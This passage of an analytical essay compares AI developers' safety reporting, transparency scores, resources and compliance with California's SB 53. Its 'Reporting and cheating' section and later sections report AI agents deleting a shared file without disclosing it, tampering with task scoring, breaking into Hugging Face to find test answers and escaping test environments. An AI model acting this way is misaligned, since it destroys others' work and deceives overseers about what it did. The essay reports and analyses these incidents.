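Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%. Then came Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which all have huge revenues, scored about half as high as Anthropic.

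A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The frameworks are public, so copying the best passages would take very little work, though keeping the promises in them might take a great deal. Companies also earn points for promises they may break. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a card after committing to share its test results.

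*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led project, measures openness more broadly. It scores 13 companies on 100 items, from training data to how people use the finished model. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, two start-ups that sell mainly to businesses, were also in the top group, which averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, Meta got about 32 and Mistral about 17. The index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14 each.

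The average index score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made several items harder. But some companies also stopped sharing information they had shared before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. It prepared its own report for the index in 2024 but left the researchers to prepare it in 2025, when it could surely better afford the staff time.

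Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. The researchers inferred this from how widely the scores vary and didn't observe companies making the choice. The article also says xAI shares no information about its models' risks. By the time the index came out in December 2025, xAI had published four cards with safety test results, so its score was probably somewhat out of date.

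A company's customers seem to matter more than its size. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the others on training data, computing and other inputs. This fits the theory that silence hurts a company most when its buyers are sceptical. Cohere is an exception, because it also sells mainly to businesses but had the weakest of the twelve safety frameworks.

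The newest comparison is the AI Safety Index of July 2026. The Future of Life Institute used 37 indicators to collect evidence on nine companies, with a cutoff of 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The indicators cover much more than reporting, including how models perform on safety tests, whether staff can safely raise concerns, and military use. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

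The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey for this index. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the previous survey. Z.ai is far smaller than Alibaba, so the effort of filling in a survey is unlikely to explain why Z.ai replied and Alibaba did not.

### Page counts

According to a July 2026 discussion of system cards, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 was 319 pages long, a report by Meta about 160, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 77, and Google's for Gemini 3 26. Google has by far the largest revenue of the four and wrote the shortest document. However, Gemini 3 was the oldest of the three named models, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon a year later was more than 90 pages long.

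Anthropic's cards have grown longer as its revenue has risen. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A lack of money could explain why the earlier assessment was shorter, but the newer model could also do far more, particularly in hacking, so there was more to test.

Length is a poor measure of a model card's quality because cards differ in what they cover. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected about 476,000 words from 22 cards and related documents and found that some cards mostly report benchmark scores, while others give much more space to safety tests or the release decision. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may run different versions of it or let their models reason for different lengths of time.

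A long card can also make results hard to find. At 250 words a minute, the collection would take about 32 hours to read. Few customers would do that, and a company that wanted to hide a bad result could put it late in the card. A shorter card that gave each result, the threshold for concern and the reason for the conclusion would be more useful to most readers.

Page counts are even harder to compare because Google's model cards for Flash rely on results published elsewhere. A company that repeated such results in every card would look more open without telling readers anything new.

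### Resources and scores compared

The table lists the four scorecards alongside rough measures of each company's resources. For listed companies, it uses annual revenue from their published results. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are yearly rates based on July 2026, from the Financial Times as cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Smaller companies publish less about their finances, so for Mistral and Z.ai the table gives the amount raised in one funding round or stock market listing. A dash means the researchers did not score the company.

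| Company | Revenue or funding | White House commitments | Safety framework | Transparency index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $638 billion (2024) | 66.7% | 18% | About 40* | – |
| Apple | $391 billion (2024) | 13.3% | – | – | – |
| Google | $350 billion (Alphabet, 2024) | 76.7% | 20% | About 40* | 2.01 |
| Meta | $165 billion (2024) | 66.7% | 21% | About 32 | 1.32 |
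| Alibaba | $137 billion (year to March 2025) | – | None published | 26 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion (July 2026 rate) | 80% | 34% | About 40* | 2.66 |
| IBM | $63 billion (2024) | 53.3% | – | 95 | – |
| OpenAI | Over $40 billion (July 2026 rate) | 83.3% | 33% | About 40* | 2.28 |
| xAI | Parent SpaceX raised $75 billion (June 2026) | – | 16% | 14 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion raised (September 2025) | – | None published | About 17 | 0.33 |
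| Z.ai | About $560 million raised (January 2026) | – | None published | – | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | Not public | – | None published | 32 | 0.47 |

*Average for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic scored highest of the four and OpenAI lowest.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead much richer companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon in three of the four columns. By the end of 2024, when it was far smaller, Anthropic had already done enough to score 80% on the White House commitments.

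The AI Safety Index includes eight companies with some public measure of resources. From richest to poorest, they are roughly Google, Meta, Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. A rank correlation measures how closely this order matches the order of their scores. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, then

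1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 46) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.45

Richer companies tended to score somewhat better, but random shuffling would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. The correlation also depends on xAI's place in the wealth ranking, and falls to about 0.19 if xAI is ranked fourth because of the money SpaceX raised.

Mistral came last and has far less money than the American leaders, which is the best evidence that money matters. But Z.ai apparently has even less than Mistral and scored more than twice as high. The estimated cost of a system card is only about 0.2% of what Z.ai raised in its listing.

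A parent company's revenue may also be a poor measure of what its AI staff can spend. Amazon earns much of its revenue from selling goods, and a safety team there might still have to compete for computing time. Anthropic's revenue comes almost entirely from AI, so its leaders may find it easier to spend money on testing.

The companies also work under different laws. The Future of Life Institute thinks the grades of the three Chinese developers largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Companies that let people download their models are hard to compare with those that don't, because outsiders can test a downloaded model. Stanford CRFM found that the five developers of downloadable models were more transparent on average than the other eight. Yet DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the best-known of the five, were all in the bottom half.

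The most serious limit is that the scorecards leave out companies too poor to build a leading model. Almost all the companies they cover can afford safety tests. The scorecards are therefore decent evidence that lack of money doesn't explain the differences among large developers, but they can't show whether it stops a university group or a very small start-up from running those tests.

### Reporting and cheating

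A company could write excellent reports about models that behave badly. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It allows a rough comparison between reporting and behavior because it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and wrote the tests itself, so the results don't depend on what developers choose to publish.

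Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Other kinds of cheating include tampering with the software that scores the task.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Developer's AI Safety Index score |
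|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 2.01 |

Developers that report well also tend, to some extent, to have better-behaved models. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers in the AI Safety Index. Grok 4.7 did very badly, and downloadable models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

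Google's results don't fit this pattern. Its two models in the table differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 do. A company's overall score is therefore a poor predictor of how any one of its models will behave. Wealth is also a poor predictor, since Google and Nvidia are both richer than Anthropic and made some of the models that cheated most.

The reports themselves probably don't make models cheat less. A company with a strong safety team may be better at both writing reports and training models not to cheat. A model's age and size could matter too. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a smaller model from early September, while Gray Swan's report on Gemini 4 Neon dates from mid-November.

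OpenAI's low rate also covers only the situations that Gray Swan tested. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, which is the same kind of cheating with much worse consequences. InternetUA also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that happens often, a cheating rate is a better indicator of a model's risk than the length of its system card.

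## Whether press criticism and legal duties changed what firms published

A scandal or a new law barely changes the cost of writing a system card, so if a developer then starts publishing on time, the most likely reason is that failing to publish now has worse consequences. California tried to strengthen those consequences with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI has been late more often since then than in the last months of 2025, while Google had already improved before the law applied. OpenAI now publishes its cards, but a watchdog accuses it of leaving out risk ratings that it had promised in a legally binding document.

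The earlier inequality needs one more term to describe this. If F is what a company expects to lose by staying silent, through fines or bad press, it publishes when

B + F > M + D + L

A scandal or a law raises F without changing M, the money the company spends on the report. A law can also raise L, the disclosure cost, because a company may now have to pay if it breaks a promise it published.

### What SB 53 requires

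Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Even so, lawmakers weakened it after the tech industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). One reason lawmakers gave for the law was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

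The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Grok 4 would probably have qualified. Epoch AI estimated that xAI trained it for 246 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. If xAI achieved 35% of that speed, the total was

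246 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.35 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

Each of these developers must publish a "transparency report" on its website "before, or concurrently with" making a new frontier model available to others. The same applies to a substantially modified version of an existing model. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer.

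The law requires more of "large" developers, those that took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Their reports must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their safety frameworks. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

A few pages would satisfy the law, since it requires only summaries and doesn't prescribe any particular test. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore comply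 without saying anything about flattery or political bias.

Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe and justify what they cut, and keep the full version for five years. Being allowed to redact should reduce companies' fear of helping competitors, but not their fear of publishing embarrassing results.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the role of outside testers, but the developer sets the thresholds itself. It can also change them, or withdraw a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

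Only California's attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer must publish but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance, and so must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects employees who report violations. But if officials learn of most breaches from journalists and watchdogs, the threat of enforcement depends partly on press scrutiny.

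### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, the bill Bores championed, requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, as SB 53 does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American state bills and foreign rules repeatedly contain the same four provisions: a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk.

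The European Union's AI Act also places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI uses one document for its legal duties in both Europe and California. According to Tech Jack Solutions, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for the European duties and an American one for California's.

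### The fine as a share of revenue

The table compares California's maximum fine for one violation with the revenue figures used earlier. The last column shows 3% of that revenue, which is roughly the maximum European fine.

| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share | Time to take in $1 million | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion | 0.0003% | 90 seconds | $10.5 billion |
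| Meta | $165 billion | 0.0006% | 3 minutes | $5 billion |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.0015% | 8 minutes | $2 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.0025% | 13 minutes | $1.2 billion |
| A company just large enough for SB 53's fines | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $15 million |

California's maximum fine is slightly smaller than the estimated $1.15 million cost of a system card. A company that cared only about money would therefore rather pay the fine than write the card, even if it were certain to get caught. It would have a stronger reason to do so if writing the card delayed its launch. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a company $35 million in profit, which is 35 times the maximum fine.

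The maximum European fine is large enough to change this calculation. A 1% chance of losing $1.2 billion is an expected loss of $12 million, about ten times the estimated cost of a card. But a regulator would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a card published a week late.

If SB 53 gets large companies to publish, the size of the fine is therefore probably not the reason. Company lawyers may insist on compliance whatever the penalty, and staff may object more to breaking a law than a voluntary promise. A court ruling against a company could also hurt it in other lawsuits or with customers that have strict purchasing rules.

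### Reporting before and after January 2026

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 42 days late. Next three cards: on time | Grok 4.20 (beta): 28 days late. Grok 4.5: 6 days late. Grok 4.6: on time |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: first card 22 days late, dangerous-capability results 45 days late. Gemini 3 Pro: on time | Deep Think update: results probably 7 days late. Gemini 4 Argon: on time for general release |
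| OpenAI | Deep Research: weeks late. o3: on time. GPT-4.1: no report | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: cards published, contents disputed |
| Meta | Llama 4: thin card | A report of about 160 pages |

xAI's average delay was 10.5 days in 2025 and about 11 in 2026, counting cards published on time as zero. There were too few releases for these averages to mean much, but they don't suggest that SB 53 made xAI more punctual. The company published three cards in a row on time before the law took effect, then published the next two in the table after the launch date.

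xAI's improvement in 2025 fits press criticism better. It published the cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast after the outcry over Grok 4 but before Newsom had signed the bill. Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro appeared in November, when the law was on the books but not yet in force. Neither company faced a fine under SB 53 for being late at that point. However, SB 53 had been before the legislature since January 2025, so both may have been preparing for it.

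In 2025 critics objected that OpenAI had not published a report, and in 2026 they have mostly argued over what its reports leave out. The law may have contributed to this change by ruling out some of the old excuses. OpenAI defended not publishing a report on GPT-4.1 by saying it was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models did better. SB 53 instead sets a threshold in computing operations, so a model above it needs a report even if its developer sells a stronger one.

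Google's preview defence would also be weaker today, because SB 53 has no exception for previews and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to anyone. The law is less clear about early access for selected users. In 2026 Google gave its new flagships, Gemini 4 Argon and then the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected cyber defenders about two weeks before everyone else. A developer doesn't need to publish a report if it shares a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. Google said it wanted feedback on Carbon before the wider release, which fits that exemption, but the defenders presumably also used the model to protect their own systems.

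Another gap affects the Deep Think update. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each developer states in its own framework how it decides whether a change is big enough. Google therefore still has considerable freedom to judge that an update doesn't qualify.

Meta's reporting is the hardest to compare because Llama 4 and the model in the longer report are very different products, and a report's length is a poor measure of its quality.

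### Whether Grok 4.5's card met the law

Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla by 28 June 2026, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). This testing probably didn't trigger the legal duty to publish, because SpaceX owns xAI and Tesla could be said to be evaluating the model.

The 8 July launch of Grok 4.5 almost certainly came before its model card. *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the launch that day. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Musk had named 9 July as the public release date, and by that morning *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had rolled the model out. The card is dated 14 July, five or six days later.

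Among other defences, SpaceXAI might argue that the real release of Grok 4.5 was still to come, because its *Model Card* (2026) said the company would add the model to its consumer apps "at a later date". That argument seems weak, because by the date of the card SpaceXAI was already offering the model to software developers and to every user of the coding tool Cursor. The law covers making a model available to any "third party for use", which includes businesses as well as consumers.

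SpaceXAI might also say that Grok 4.5 is below the computing limit. It gave no computing figure in the card's training section. But it called Grok 4.5 its most intelligent model yet, and the older Grok 4 probably used about three times the limit.

SpaceXAI's best defence would be that it had published the required details elsewhere. The law doesn't require a system card, so a short web page with the right summaries would have been enough. But if the card was SpaceXAI's only report, the card was probably late under the law.

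The card may also fall short on content. Its introduction covers intended uses, restrictions and types of input, but not the release date or supported languages. Its table of contents has no section on the company's safety framework or on outside evaluators' role in the risk assessment. SpaceXAI could have added most of this in an hour, so the omissions look more like inattention than an attempt to save effort.

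Grok 4.20 raises a similar question, with a longer gap. If xAI opened the beta to developers on 10 March, it offered the model for four weeks without a card. Its lawyers could argue that the beta was mainly for evaluation, but that would be harder if customers were paying to use the model in their own products.

The fine for a late report would be at most $1 million if the whole delay counts as one violation, but the law doesn't say whether each day is a separate one. The attorney general's public comments have mostly been about other companies. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

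### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 to draw wide attention, a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that the company's framework required against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work independently for long enough to need them. For this it relied on indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that one of OpenAI's older and weaker models already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the supposedly ambiguous wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Nolan reported.

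If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could have revised it before the launch, as SB 53 allows. Instead it explained its interpretation in its report on the model. The law excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Even if OpenAI was sincere, a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

In May OpenAI followed Anthropic in publishing a separate document for the regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it would place each new model in one of three tiers for every category, with different safeguards for each tier.

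In September, the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, that OpenAI had never published tiers for its models. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company published none for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 in July or for GPT-6 Astra in September. The group counted at least three violations. Tyler Johnston, its founder, said of companies and their frameworks that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but they then have to follow those rules.

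OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. This reply has some merit for cyberattacks, because OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, "critical", under the old framework. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older framework has no such category, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment two months earlier.

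The possible burden of complying differs a lot between the two disputes. Extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex might have taken months of work or made the product less useful. But if OpenAI had already assessed its later models in all four categories, publishing the tiers meant adding twelve numbers to three system cards. If the numbers were missing because OpenAI had skipped the loss-of-control assessment, doing it properly could have taken far longer.

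Either way, the maximum fine for three violations would be $3 million, which OpenAI takes in about every 40 minutes.

### A stronger law and an older one

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law.

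The request followed the attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report. The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

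OpenAI proposed defining the new incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outsider's security and expose the outsider's confidential information. This definition closely matches what OpenAI had already admitted to, so the rule would have added few burdens for OpenAI for that kind of incident while requiring its competitors to be equally open. As reported, the request didn't include bigger fines or independent checks of system cards.

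The scandal wasn't the only reason OpenAI changed its position. In June, before the attack, it had proposed a federal framework based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI probably wouldn't support a national version of these rules if it found the reports very expensive.

The best-known enforcement so far has relied on older laws. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

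California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI apparently learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

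These are only allegations, but they concern how OpenAI ran its tests, which matters more to the public than whether a card came out a week late. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If so, the company hasn't been very forthcoming even in response to a formal demand from the attorney general.

California doesn't appear to have brought a public case under SB 53. After the first allegation against OpenAI, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In almost a year, developers have seen no published penalty for late or incomplete reports.

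This could change as the state gets better at checking what companies report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In its account, the state trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose what they find, and government bodies then verify their claims. This description is somewhat hopeful, since SB 53 gives officials no general power to inspect a developer's tests. The report leaves open important choices, such as how detailed a framework should be, and calls for stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Two of its writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, one to Anthropic and one to the California office that receives the incident reports.

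### Law, press, customers and shareholders

The legal duty with the clearest effect was California's other disclosure law, AB 2013. In a lawsuit over the law, xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company still posted a limited summary of its training data two days before the law took effect, almost certainly because of the law.

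SB 53 may have had a similar effect on frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote new documents to satisfy the law, and each time critics complained either that the new document did less than the company's voluntary policy or that the company hadn't followed it. Legal force can also make companies promise less. In August 2025 xAI made releasing a model conditional on its honesty score. By July 2026, when breaking such a rule could lead to a fine, SpaceXAI called the score an indicator. The company may have had other reasons for the change, since it had also changed the test.

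If the law were shaping the cards, developers might keep the tests related to catastrophic risk and drop others. SpaceXAI's recent cards partly fit this pattern. The company kept its tests on weapons and hacking but dropped the one for political bias. However, it also kept tests for self-harm, which SB 53 doesn't require, and dropped the alignment audit, which could have helped it assess the risk of losing control.

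Press criticism has worked faster than the law but on narrower targets. Anthropic promised within a day of the outcry to make Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction visible, and after 60 lawmakers signed a letter, Google confirmed that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company addressed the specific complaint. The effect may also wear off, since xAI released Grok 4.20 without a card eight months after the scandal over Grok 4.

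Customers seem to have influenced what cards contained more than when firms published them. SpaceXAI filled most of its Grok 4.5 card with comparisons that would interest a buyer. It sold the model first to businesses, presumably its most demanding customers, but they evidently didn't insist on seeing the card before the launch.

Shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading statements, but that risk didn't prevent lapses at Alphabet and Meta, which had been listed for years when they released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. SpaceX launched Grok 4.5 without a card less than four weeks after going public. Its next card was on time, and a list of corrections followed a few days later, which could be a delayed effect of the listing.

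The influences on Google's more recent reports are nearly impossible to separate. Google published its long report on Gemini 4 Argon nine months after SB 53 took effect, ten weeks after the European Commission gained the power to fine it, and about a year after the lawmakers' letter. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary review of new models, and it had more to report because Argon could do more than any earlier Gemini model.
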